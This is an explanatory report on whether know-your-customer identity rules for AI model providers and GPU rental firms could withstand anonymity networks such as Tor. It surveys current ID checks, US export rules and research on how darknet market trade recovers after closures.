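# Would Know-Your-Customer Rules for AI Inference Providers Survive Anonymity Networks?

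## What would the rules check, and what do anonymity networks hide?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who a customer is before serving them, and to keep records. Banks have followed such rules for decades. Nover recounts in *Banking rules are coming to AI* that the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 began government monitoring of who was using banks for illicit purposes, and that the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, required fuller customer identification. Researchers and governments have since proposed similar rules for companies that run AI models for others or rent out the chips to run them. Anyone who used a model to write malware or plan an attack would then have a name on record.

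Anonymity networks hide less of what know-your-customer rules would check than one might expect, which weakens the obvious objection that people can hide who they are online. Tor, the best-known way of doing this, is an anonymity network that relays traffic so that the receiving site cannot see where it came from.

### Who sells AI access to whom

A model maker trains an AI model, and an inference provider runs a trained model on its own machines to answer customers' requests. Often one company does both, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Cloud companies also serve models that others trained, and both Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's Claude. The same model can therefore be available from several providers, each with its own account records. Software sends requests to a provider through a channel called an API. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill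 and lets anyone who has it use that account.

A gateway passes customers' requests on to several AI models, sometimes without the model makers' authorisation. The model maker's customer is the gateway, and the maker can see who is using the gateway only if it passes on their details. A GPU rental firm rents out AI chips by the hour. Its customers choose which model to run, usually an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run without the maker's involvement.

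The customer may be a person, a company, or a company with thousands of users of its own, so a provider can know its customer without knowing who typed the request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of possible controls on running models, distinguishes the developer, the deployer, the end user and the fine-tuner (who retrains or builds on a finished model), because any of them may be misbehaving.

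### What a KYC rule asks for

The international template for know-your-customer rules comes from banking. The Financial Action Task Force sets a standard for financial institutions worldwide, and CFATF's *Recommendation 10* is the Caribbean task force's copy of it. It bans anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. The institution must identify the customer, verify that identity from reliable independent sources, find out who owns or controls a corporate customer, and understand what the account is for. If it cannot do so, it must not open the account, or must close an existing one.

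The most detailed draft rule for rented computing is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would require cloud companies to collect at least each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which they use the account. Customers can give false details, but the draft requires verification only for foreign customers and foreign owners. For them, the company would have to check the details against documents or other evidence until it has a "reasonable belief" about who the person is. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it considered them unduly burdensome. If the customer is a company, the same checks apply to any individual who exercises substantial control over it or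 owns at least 25 percent of it, a test that regulators use against shell companies.

The provider then screens the names against lists of people and firms that it may not serve. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose using the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names organisations subject to export restrictions. They also recommend that providers keep records of the customers they served and refused, for investigators to use.

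Egan and Heim, however, designed their proposal for large training runs and excluded inference. Their checks would start at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Collecting directors' names and incorporation papers suits a customer who is contracting for a large cluster of chips. Inference, as Ansari points out, consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and no one has worked out in detail how bank-style checks would apply. The big providers already tie requests to accounts and log them, but Ansari calls this account identity, not full regulatory KYC.

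The banking standard lets an institution rely on the identification it has already done unless it has reason to doubt it. It does not require a new check at every request, which no provider could carry out. The check therefore identifies an account's owner at one moment. If the owner later sells or lends the account, or a thief steals the key, the name on file stays the same.

Monitoring what customers do is meant to catch that kind of change. It is separate from checking who they are, although the banking standard puts both in one recommendation. An inference provider can in principle examine the requests themselves. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default, with exceptions for approved customers. A GPU rental firm knows how many chip-hours a customer used and how the chips were connected, but as Egan and Heim note, it often cannot tell what the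 work was for, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at the data. Identity therefore probably matters more at the rental firm.

Identity checks and monitoring are each weak without the other. A person with a genuine passport can still ask for malware. If a provider monitors well but doesn't check identities, a person banned for abuse can return with a new email address.

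### How Tor relays traffic

Tor runs on more than 6,000 relays, which are servers operated by universities, activist groups, hosting companies and others. According to Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor*, the user's software downloads a signed directory of relays, chooses a path through typically three of them, and agrees a separate set of encryption keys with each. It then wraps every message in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer before passing the message on.

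The first relay has the user's network address but not the destination. The middle relay has only the addresses of the relays on either side of it. The last relay, called the exit, connects to the website, so it has the destination but not the user's address. It can read the content only if the connection to the website is unencrypted. The website receives the exit's address. The user's internet provider can see that they are using Tor but not what for.

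No single relay can reveal both ends of the connection, and Tor picks its three relays from different operators to preserve this separation. But someone who can watch traffic entering and leaving the network at the same time may match the two by timing and volume. According to *Limitations of the Tor network*, published by the makers of Tails, an operating system built around Tor, no anonymity network fast enough for web browsing can rule this out completely.

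Tor can also hide the location of a site's server from its visitors. A site that people reach through Tor in this way is called an onion service. Darknet markets, where vendors sell mostly illegal goods for cryptocurrency, run as onion services.

### Address, payment and legal identity

A customer who wants to stay unknown to an AI provider must hide their network address, means of payment and legal identity.

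Tor hides a user's network address by making its users look like one another, but they do not look like ordinary visitors. Their traffic leaves the network through servers called exits. The list of exits is public, and many websites block them or require visitors using them to solve a puzzle. The US cybersecurity agency CISA points network defenders to the list for flagging suspicious traffic. Tor Project's *How to block or restrict Tor users from accessing your service* supplies the list to site owners but recommends trying milder measures first, such as letting Tor users read but not post. A provider that wants no Tor traffic can refuse most of it with little effort. Residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from an ordinary household connection, are harder to block because their addresses are not on that list.

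Payment gives a provider an indirect identity check, because a card or bank transfer usually leads back to an account whose holder a bank has already identified. For riskier customers, the banking standard suggests requiring the first payment to come from an account in the customer's own name at a bank with similar checks. Cryptocurrency is harder to trace to a person, though not always impossible. Tor doesn't change what either kind of payment reveals, and a provider can refuse cryptocurrency.

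Legal identity is the person or company that a court could hold responsible, and Tor does not hide it. If you sign in to a website through Tor, the site still does not know your location, but it does know who you are, according to Tor Project's *Most Frequently Asked Questions*. A provider can demand an identity document whatever address the request came from. Anthropic already does so in some cases, requiring a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. To get past such a check without revealing who they are, a person needs somebody else's identity or an account that somebody else has already verified.

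Anonymity networks threaten KYC mainly by sheltering markets that sell accounts, identity papers and stolen API keys. *Shedding Light on the Dark*, by Chan, He and colleagues, explains how these markets work. Tor hides where the site and its users are, buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and an escrow account holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery, so strangers can trade without learning each other's names. Drugs make up an estimated two-thirds of the transactions, but stolen payment cards are also sold. Accounts, identity papers and API keys suit these markets better than drugs do because they don't have to be posted, and AI accounts are already traded in this and other ways.

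Someone who buys a verified account no longer needs Tor. They can connect from an ordinary address with a key that bills to a real customer who passed every check, so blocking Tor connections to the provider would not affect them. Whether the rules work depends on how easy such accounts are to get, what they cost, and how long they last before the provider notices.

### Deterrence, displacement and chokepoints

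Chan and colleagues write that after police make arrests on a darknet market, the remaining traders may carry on as before, stop, or move to another market. A person who runs into an identity check has much the same options.

Deterrence happens when people stop misusing a service, or never start, because misuse has become harder or riskier. A would-be fraudster who gives up when asked for a passport has been deterred. Of the factors that might deter crime, the certainty of being caught has the strongest evidence, according to research reviews that Chan and colleagues summarise. An identity check should raise that certainty, as long as the name on the account belongs to the person using it.

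Displacement is misuse that continues in another place, by another method or through other people. The simplest kind is displacement by place, in which a customer whom one provider turns away splits the work among other providers or jurisdictions, a possibility that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for its rule, that foreign hackers move quickly to replacement servers after an attack.

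Some people respond to a control by changing their methods. According to the Tor Project, a group of abusers on the chat network Freenode was using Tor to blend in with other users. When Freenode began labelling everyone who connected through Tor as anonymous, the group went back to open proxies and networks of hijacked computers. Similarly, once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their money into smaller sums. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same with computing work if a rule has a fixed threshold.

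Displacement through other people happens when a banned customer asks a cousin with a clean record to open an account, or when a new offender takes over the business an old one dropped. The Bureau also worried that foreign resellers might keep no records of their customers.

These outcomes can occur together. If half the misusers give up and half go elsewhere, the measure has done some good, but counting everyone who left the regulated provider as a success would overstate the benefit.

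A chokepoint is a step that many offenders depend on, few parties supply and the law can reach. Egan and Heim make a chokepoint argument for regulating cloud companies. Training the most advanced models takes enormous clusters of chips, only a few firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent them out, and most cloud providers are in the United States. Running a small open-weight model on one's own computer involves no such step, so Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in provider-based controls.

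### Four kinds of misuser

When the Commerce Department first asked for comments on its cloud rule, in 2021, some commenters replied that it would be ineffective because malicious hackers are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. That is plausible for some misusers and much less so for others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a range of misusers whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misuse.

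The casual misuser acts on impulse or out of curiosity, for example to make a fake receipt or an insulting picture of a classmate. They have no plan and little reason to spend money. A request for a passport will put many of them off, though some will use a free tool without checks if one is easy to find.

For a profit-seeking criminal, an identity check adds the cost of a bought account. If the account costs less than the scam brings in, the scam continues. If accounts become expensive or stop working quickly, the criminal may turn to other work. Spyware vendors don't fit this pattern well, because a registered company with real directors could pass an identity check in its own name, and only screening or monitoring would stop it.

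A state-backed team has salaries, time and front companies, and its own government is unlikely to hand its members over. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Nover interviewed about the Commerce proposal, expected China to find a way around it and thought the proposal would gain "a few years". In the related case of a highly capable state that runs the models itself, Ansari rates none of the twenty controls in the survey as adequate.

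The last type is the lone person seeking mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Such a person may expect to be caught or to die, so the threat of punishment does little to deter them. But they may have no criminal contacts and no revenue to pay for accounts, so an obstacle that a fraud gang would easily get past could delay them for some time. A name on file could also help the police before an attack, if monitoring has flagged the person. But a rule that stopped nine-tenths of such attempts, which would be a great success against scams, would still leave the possibility of a catastrophe.

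## Which identity checks apply to AI models and rented GPUs today?

Neither US federal law nor European Union law requires inference providers to verify the identities of ordinary customers. OpenAI and Anthropic verify some customers under their own terms of service and decide whom to ask. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required data centres abroad that rent out chips to look into who owns their customers. They need a licence only if they supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other places named in the rule. The rule does not cover someone who rents a few GPUs or pays for a monthly chatbot subscription.

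### OpenAI's checks on developers and ChatGPT users

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, an identity check for developers who use its API. A developer had to show a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Verification unlocked OpenAI's advanced models and some additional features.

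OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current version, which can involve a business check, a personal check or both. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the organisation for risk. For the personal check, somebody must photograph an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and mobile driving licences. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and the page no longer mentions the 90-day interval.

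OpenAI requires developers to pass this identity check for certain products, models or programmes, but not to open an account. Developers who fail it keep the access they already have. A fraudster who can write scam emails with a less advanced model may therefore never have to show identification.

Most ChatGPT users face an age check instead, if they face any check. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how long the account has existed, when they are active, how they use the service and what age they gave, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news article. If the system classifies someone as a minor, ChatGPT restricts potentially harmful content until they prove their age with a selfie, an ID or both. Users it classifies as adults, including criminals, don't have to provide this proof.

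In June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live video selfie. Wallstreetcn took this as a sign that identity checks were spreading to ordinary users, though one screenshot is weak evidence. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says only that the company "occasionally" needs more information, such as a copy of a government ID, to confirm that users are eligible. The company makes no exceptions for the people it asks.

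OpenAI's strictest published check is for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives security researchers abilities that ordinary accounts lack. Applicants go through a government ID check, further KYC checks and an assessment of signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Anyone who doesn't comply returns to standard access.

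The passkey keeps out a thief who has only the password, but it does less against a member who willingly hands over the device. On its application form for organisations, OpenAI concedes that its identification measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and also relies on its other cyber safeguards.

### Anthropic's photo checks

Anthropic began rolling out photo ID and selfie checks in April 2026. Users may face one when they try to use certain capabilities, during what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

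Anthropic can still ban users after verifying their identity, for reasons that include being under 18, repeatedly breaking its usage policy and having created the account from an unsupported location. The check thus helps to enforce age and regional limits as well as to stop abuse.

Anthropic then changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. The new policy allows it to ask some users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said this applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page lists broader triggers, including the use of particular features. Either way, most Claude users are unlikely to be asked, and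 Anthropic could widen the group without a change in the law.

### Anthropic's limits on ownership

Anthropic also refuses some customers because of where they are or who owns them. It has long barred use from certain regions, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those regions, because such companies had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can compel companies they control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate.

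A clarification of Anthropic's bar on entities tied to unsupported regions took effect on 12 November 2026. The bar covers any entity that is headquartered or incorporated in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations from one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The clarification came with a wider revision of Anthropic's rules, and the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifying existing rules.

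Ownership is harder to establish than location. A network address or a passport gives no information about a company's shareholders, so Anthropic would need company records or an honest answer from the customer. The test is also looser than the 25 percent ownership test in the US Commerce Department's 2024 draft. A company in which a Chinese investor holds 40 percent would pass Anthropic's test unless that investor also controlled it. (The draft would only have put the investor's name on file, whereas Anthropic turns the customer away.)

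EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Chinese passports, while others said they could still use Claude. A Chinese citizen living in a supported country may be eligible.

OpenAI also lists the countries where it supports its API and warns that it may block accounts that use the API, or offer access to it, anywhere else.

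### Customers who come through a middleman

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and to users of other companies' products that contain Claude. It can bind these people even when Anthropic does not have their names, and identifying them is up to the company that gives them access.

OpenAI has begun to regulate some of these middlemen. Since 20 November 2026, its *Usage policies* (2026) have required anyone who runs a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to get the company's review and approval first. The requirement covers gateways and model routers, which choose a model for each request. An app does not need approval merely because it uses an OpenAI model to power its own features, so a shop can offer a GPT-based assistant to thousands of visitors without asking OpenAI. The rule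 is less clear about apps that do little more than pass on a user's questions.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved gateways must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with problems and align their enforcement. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the change, interprets aligned enforcement to mean that a user banned from one gateway should not be able to return through another.

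None of these conditions requires a passport check. Because a gateway's users share one account, OpenAI may have to cut them all off when one of them misuses the model. DoNews describes a partial remedy called a safety identifier, a label that the gateway can attach to each end user. It lets OpenAI act against one user without learning who they are, but it is only as reliable as the gateway's own sign-up process. Unauthorised resellers, who never apply for approval, are a separate problem.

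### The 2024 draft for rented computing

The Commerce Department's January 2024 draft was the broadest plan for rented chips. It would have required every US cloud company to run a written "customer identification program," certify it to the department each year, and keep customer records for two years after an account closed.

The draft would also have required US companies to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and to stop doing business with those that did not. The department could have exempted a company with a good enough programme for deterring abuse. It could also have restricted or banned accounts from a country, or for a person, that it linked to malicious hacking. Companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

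The draft set no minimum size, so it would have covered renting a single GPU, even on a free trial. But it applied to services on which customers can run software of their own choosing. That includes GPU rental but not chatbots or model APIs, where the provider chooses the software and the customer only sends requests. Even in full force, the draft would probably not have covered most sales of inference.

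The department took comments until the end of April 2024. No final rule appears to have followed, so the draft is not binding. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order underlying the section on training AI models. That revocation did not cover the order underlying the identification programme, which dates from January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

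The Commerce Department's new rule comes from export law instead. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. In 2009, and again in 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had taken the position that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose of the new rule as preventing companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

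The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a supplier to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers data centres that serve companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre serves.

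Chip exporters and data centres must therefore investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

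"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A server with eight H100s, which can run many large open-weight models, is at about 1 percent of the limit. Sites that share their work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from another law firm. The alert advises operators of several sites to consider keeping the computing for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

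The Bureau's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's description refers to "companies", so the limit could apply to each customer or to all such customers together. If it applies to them together, a data centre must find out where even its small customers have their headquarters. Otherwise, it can probably ignore anyone who rents only a few servers. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of totalling customers' computing power as topics for comment.

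The rule is a narrow form of KYC. It depends on where a company's owners are and how much computing the company gets, not on what individual users do. A fraud gang that rents GPUs through a British company would not trigger the licence requirement, however many it rented. The requirement also seems not to apply to data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports.

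The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files certain reports.

An earlier chip rule explicitly includes a "Know Your Customer" (KYC) requirement. According to the text published in the Federal Register in January 2026, one condition for a licence to sell certain AI chips to China is that the recipient run "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. American law thus requires some Chinese data centres to screen their users, though a GPU rental firm in Texas has no general duty to do so.

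### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the export statute to give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreign persons' use of restricted chips over a network, as it controls physical shipments. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

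The November rule already does part of what the bill is meant to do. The Bureau still licenses the movement and use of the chips rather than treating a remote login as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The bill would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's assertions about the legality of past remote-access deals contestable. But the bill itself would not require anyone to check an ID, because the department would still have to use its new power to write the rules.

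### Why a training threshold misses small-scale inference

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal is also based on the amount of computing, with a threshold at about the size of GPT-4's training run. The US government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, tell cloud companies which customers to report, and seek similar rules abroad. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over chip export controls, because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold. They set the threshold high so that the great majority of customers would not be checked.

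Everyday use falls far below such a threshold. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. Generating one token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for a model with 70 billion parameters. A user of that model would have to generate about 140 trillion tokens to match the computation used to train GPT-4. At a million tokens a day, far more than most people could read, this would take about 390,000 years.

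Even if the threshold were a thousand times lower, that user would still need 390 years to reach it. A threshold low enough to catch someone who asks for a piece of malware would catch almost everyone else too, because a harmless program of the same length takes the same amount of computing. The amount of computing used to train a model roughly indicates how capable, and so how dangerous, the model may be, but the danger from inference depends mostly on what the person asks for, and a few dozen answers may be enough to cause harm.

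The November rule measures the capacity of the hardware rather than the total work done, and it covers running models as well as training them. Its limit is also high. A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, could do GPT-4's training computation in about ten months. That limit suits a rule about Chinese AI companies but makes the rule nearly irrelevant to scammers.

### Do other laws require identity checks for inference?

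The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act contains no general requirement to identify a model's users. The accompanying code of practice gives limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard that a company might choose.

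The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. A company could meet such a requirement without keeping a name that police could later use.

China already has a form of KYC for inference. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers of software that generates text, images or video to verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile number or an identity card number. Chinese phone companies must register their customers' identities, so a mobile number can usually be traced to a person. The rules don't bind someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it themselves.

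### Checks by access route

| Access route | Check | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude account | ID and selfie for some users; ChatGPT also estimates age | Voluntary | The companies choose whom to ask |
| OpenAI API | Physical ID, business records or both, for certain models and features | Voluntary | Developers who fail keep their existing access |
| OpenAI's cyber programme | ID, KYC checks and, for individuals, a hardware passkey | Voluntary | Covers only members of the programme |
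| Claude for companies | Location, ownership and control | Voluntary | Ownership is hard to verify, and minority owners without control pass |
| Gateway to OpenAI models | OpenAI's approval of the gateway | Voluntary | OpenAI need not learn users' names, and ordinary apps are exempt |
| Large-scale GPU rental outside the US | Headquarters and ownership, with a licence for customers from listed places | US export rule, in force since 19 November 2026 | Misses small rentals and customers from other countries |
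| AI chips sold to China under licence | KYC against unauthorised remote access | Condition of the US export licence | Depends on the Chinese buyer to do the screening |
| Small GPU rental, or any rental inside the US | Whatever the rental firm asks for | No general legal duty; the 2024 draft never took effect | A firm may ask for little more than a means of payment |
| Chatbots and other generative AI services in China | Real identity, for instance through a phone number | Chinese law | Does not reach models that people run themselves abroad |
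| Open-weight model on one's own computer | None | None | There is no provider to carry out a check |

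## Where does the trade go when a darknet market closes?

When a darknet market closes, its heavy users mostly move to another market within days or weeks, often to the largest one open to them. Most of those who drop out traded little. This seems to hold whether police shut the market or its operators ran off with the money.

Past darknet market closures are relevant to identity checks for AI because sellers of verified accounts and identity papers need somewhere to trade, and police may try to close the markets they use.

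### How a darknet market works

A darknet market resembles eBay. Vendors post listings, buyers browse them, and the operators take a commission, usually without selling anything themselves. Since nobody can sue over a bad deal, the operators' main job is to give strangers some reason to trust each other.

The market's operator also runs the escrow and, as Soska and Christin (2015) explain in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, settles any dispute over whether the goods arrived. This protects buyers from vendors, but it leaves the operator holding everyone's money. Some markets advertised a safer kind of Bitcoin payment that any two of the buyer, vendor and operator could release, so the buyer and vendor could finish a sale even if the market disappeared. Evolution, one of the two largest markets in early 2015, offered it, but it did not work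 as intended and few people used it.

Buyers also leave reviews, and a vendor with hundreds of good ones can expect more business than a newcomer. Where a market requires a review for every purchase, researchers can estimate sales by multiplying each item's review count by its listed price. Soska and Christin checked this method against one vendor's leaked sales page, which showed $3,460 of sales on a day for which they had estimated $3,408.

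Finally, most vendors have signing keys from PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an encryption program that gives each user a public key and a secret key. A buyer can encrypt a delivery address with the vendor's public key so that only the vendor can read it. The vendor can also sign a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. By early 2015, close to 90 percent of vendors on Evolution and its main rival, Agora, had published a key.

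### Why markets close

A market may close because police seize it, its operators retire, or they steal the money in escrow and disappear, which users call an exit scam. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020), in *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, studied 31 markets that operated between 2011 and 2019. Exit scams ended twelve of them, police raids ended nine, and administrators closed three voluntarily. The other seven were still open in November 2019.

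Evolution's operators left in March 2015 with up to $12 million of their customers' bitcoins, according to NDARC's *Drugs & The Internet*, a bulletin from an Australian drug research centre. An exit scam like this can reduce the number of sellers more than a police raid does. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* (Van Buskirk, Bruno and colleagues, 2017) counted vendor names across 39 markets. The count fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a large police operation in November 2014, and by 910 after Evolution closed. Evolution was the biggest market at the time, so it had more vendors to lose.

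When a market's site goes down, users often can't tell at first whether a rival is attacking it, police have seized it or it has broken.

### What 24 closures did to the money

ElBahrawy and colleagues studied what happened to users and their money after the 24 closures in their sample. Bitcoin's public ledger records every payment, but it shows only addresses, which are strings of letters and digits, and one person can have thousands of them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, therefore grouped addresses that seemed to belong to the same user. For example, if a single payment draws on several addresses, one person probably controls them all. Chainalysis also identified which groups belonged to markets, partly by dealing with the markets directly.

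The dataset contains 133 million transactions among more than 38 million users, about 8.4 million of whom had dealt directly with a market. The markets' addresses sent and received $4.2 billion in total. The dataset excludes currency exchanges, where people swap bitcoins for other money.

Total trade across the markets fell after each closure but recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. The researchers judged recovery by comparing a short moving average with a longer one, a technique stock traders use to spot when a trend turns. The nine-day figure is therefore probably better evidence that trade soon began to climb again than that it had fully recovered by then.

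Here, a migrant is someone who used the closed market and then started trading on another existing market. In the week after a closure, the most popular destination took in 66.1 percent of migrants on average. Only 4 percent of migrants moved to more than one market. The most popular destination typically more than doubled its share of all darknet trade, to 27 percent, in about six days.

Users who moved after a closure tended to choose a big market, or one that already shared many users with the old one. They rarely chose a Russian-language market, even when it was the largest. Excluding Russian-language markets, the largest market by volume was the top destination after 41 percent of closures. A big market offers vendors more customers and buyers more choice, so each group has a reason to follow the other.

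#### Who moved and who left

The median migrant traded about $3,883, ten times as much as the median non-migrant, at $387. This is the best-known evidence that the users lost when a market closes are mostly small, but it somewhat exaggerates the difference. The totals include each person's trade with anyone in the data, both before and after the closure, and migrants by definition kept trading afterward. On the closed market alone, the median migrant traded $263 and the median non-migrant $74, a ratio of about three and a half.

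Some of the people who left would have done so anyway. About 38 percent of all users in the data made only one transaction, and someone who tried a market once and never returned looks the same in the data as someone put off by the closure. ElBahrawy and colleagues therefore also looked at returning users, who were active on a given day and had been active in the previous week. Five days after a typical closure, this group was at 85 percent of its level on the day of closure. They conclude that the vast majority of returning users moved.

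#### What the method cannot see

There is no list of real names to check the groups of addresses against. Chainalysis leaves an address unnamed unless it meets every test, so the data miss some users and some of the markets' own money. A cautious trader who switches to a new wallet appears as one person who quit and another who arrived. Someone who moves to a market that opened after the closure, or goes back to buying from a street dealer, does not count as a migrant either. These gaps would all make movement look smaller than it was.

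Other features of the data make the markets look more resilient than they may have been. The total includes Hydra, a Russian-language market that was the second most active in the sample. Closures elsewhere were unlikely to affect Hydra, so its steady trade would make any fall in the total look smaller. The figures also combine vendors with buyers, who are far more numerous and can move more easily because they only need a new account and have no seller's reputation to lose. Studies that follow vendors by name are a better guide to what sellers do.

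### Sellers after Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first modern darknet market. Soska and Christin estimate that it sold about $300,000 worth of goods a day in early 2013. The FBI closed it that October and arrested its founder. A rival, Black Market Reloaded, soon took over a large part of the lost trade but then chose to close, and the operator of another, Sheep Marketplace, vanished with users' money. Even so, by late January 2014 total sales were far higher than before the FBI's raid. A theft on Silk Road 2, Silk Road's successor, then set that market back for months, but its competitors did not suffer.

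Operation Onymous was a harder test, because police in the United States and 16 European countries hit several markets at once. They arrested 17 people and closed Silk Road 2, Cloud 9 and a small market called Hydra (not the Russian market of the same name). *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) uses reviews as a proxy for sales on those three markets and the two largest survivors, Agora and Evolution.

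Sales fell for about nine weeks, both overall and on the surviving markets, and fewer new dealers signed up. Sales picked up in January 2015 and eventually rose far above their level before the raids. By March almost as many dealers were active on two markets as had been active on five in October. Dealers who stayed did not raise their prices, although one would expect them to if they wanted more money for the greater risk. Buyers shifted their purchases towards fewer dealers, probably the ones they trusted.

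These numbers are rough because an independent researcher collected the data by copying the sites, sometimes four times in a week and sometimes not at all, and each copy was incomplete. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni therefore relied on long-run trends and did not attempt a formal statistical test. Soska and Christin, who collected most of their own data, also found that sales fell markedly after Onymous and recovered to more than half their earlier volume within weeks.

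#### Did the vendors move or quit?

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that very few dealers moved from the seized markets to the surviving ones, Agora and Evolution. Of the dealers who had sold only on the seized markets in the five weeks before the raids, 6 percent were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks after the raids, and 8 percent after twelve weeks. Of those who had sold only on the surviving markets, 75 percent were still selling after four weeks and 81 percent after twelve. For dealers who already had shops on both seized and surviving markets, the figures were 86 and 89 percent.

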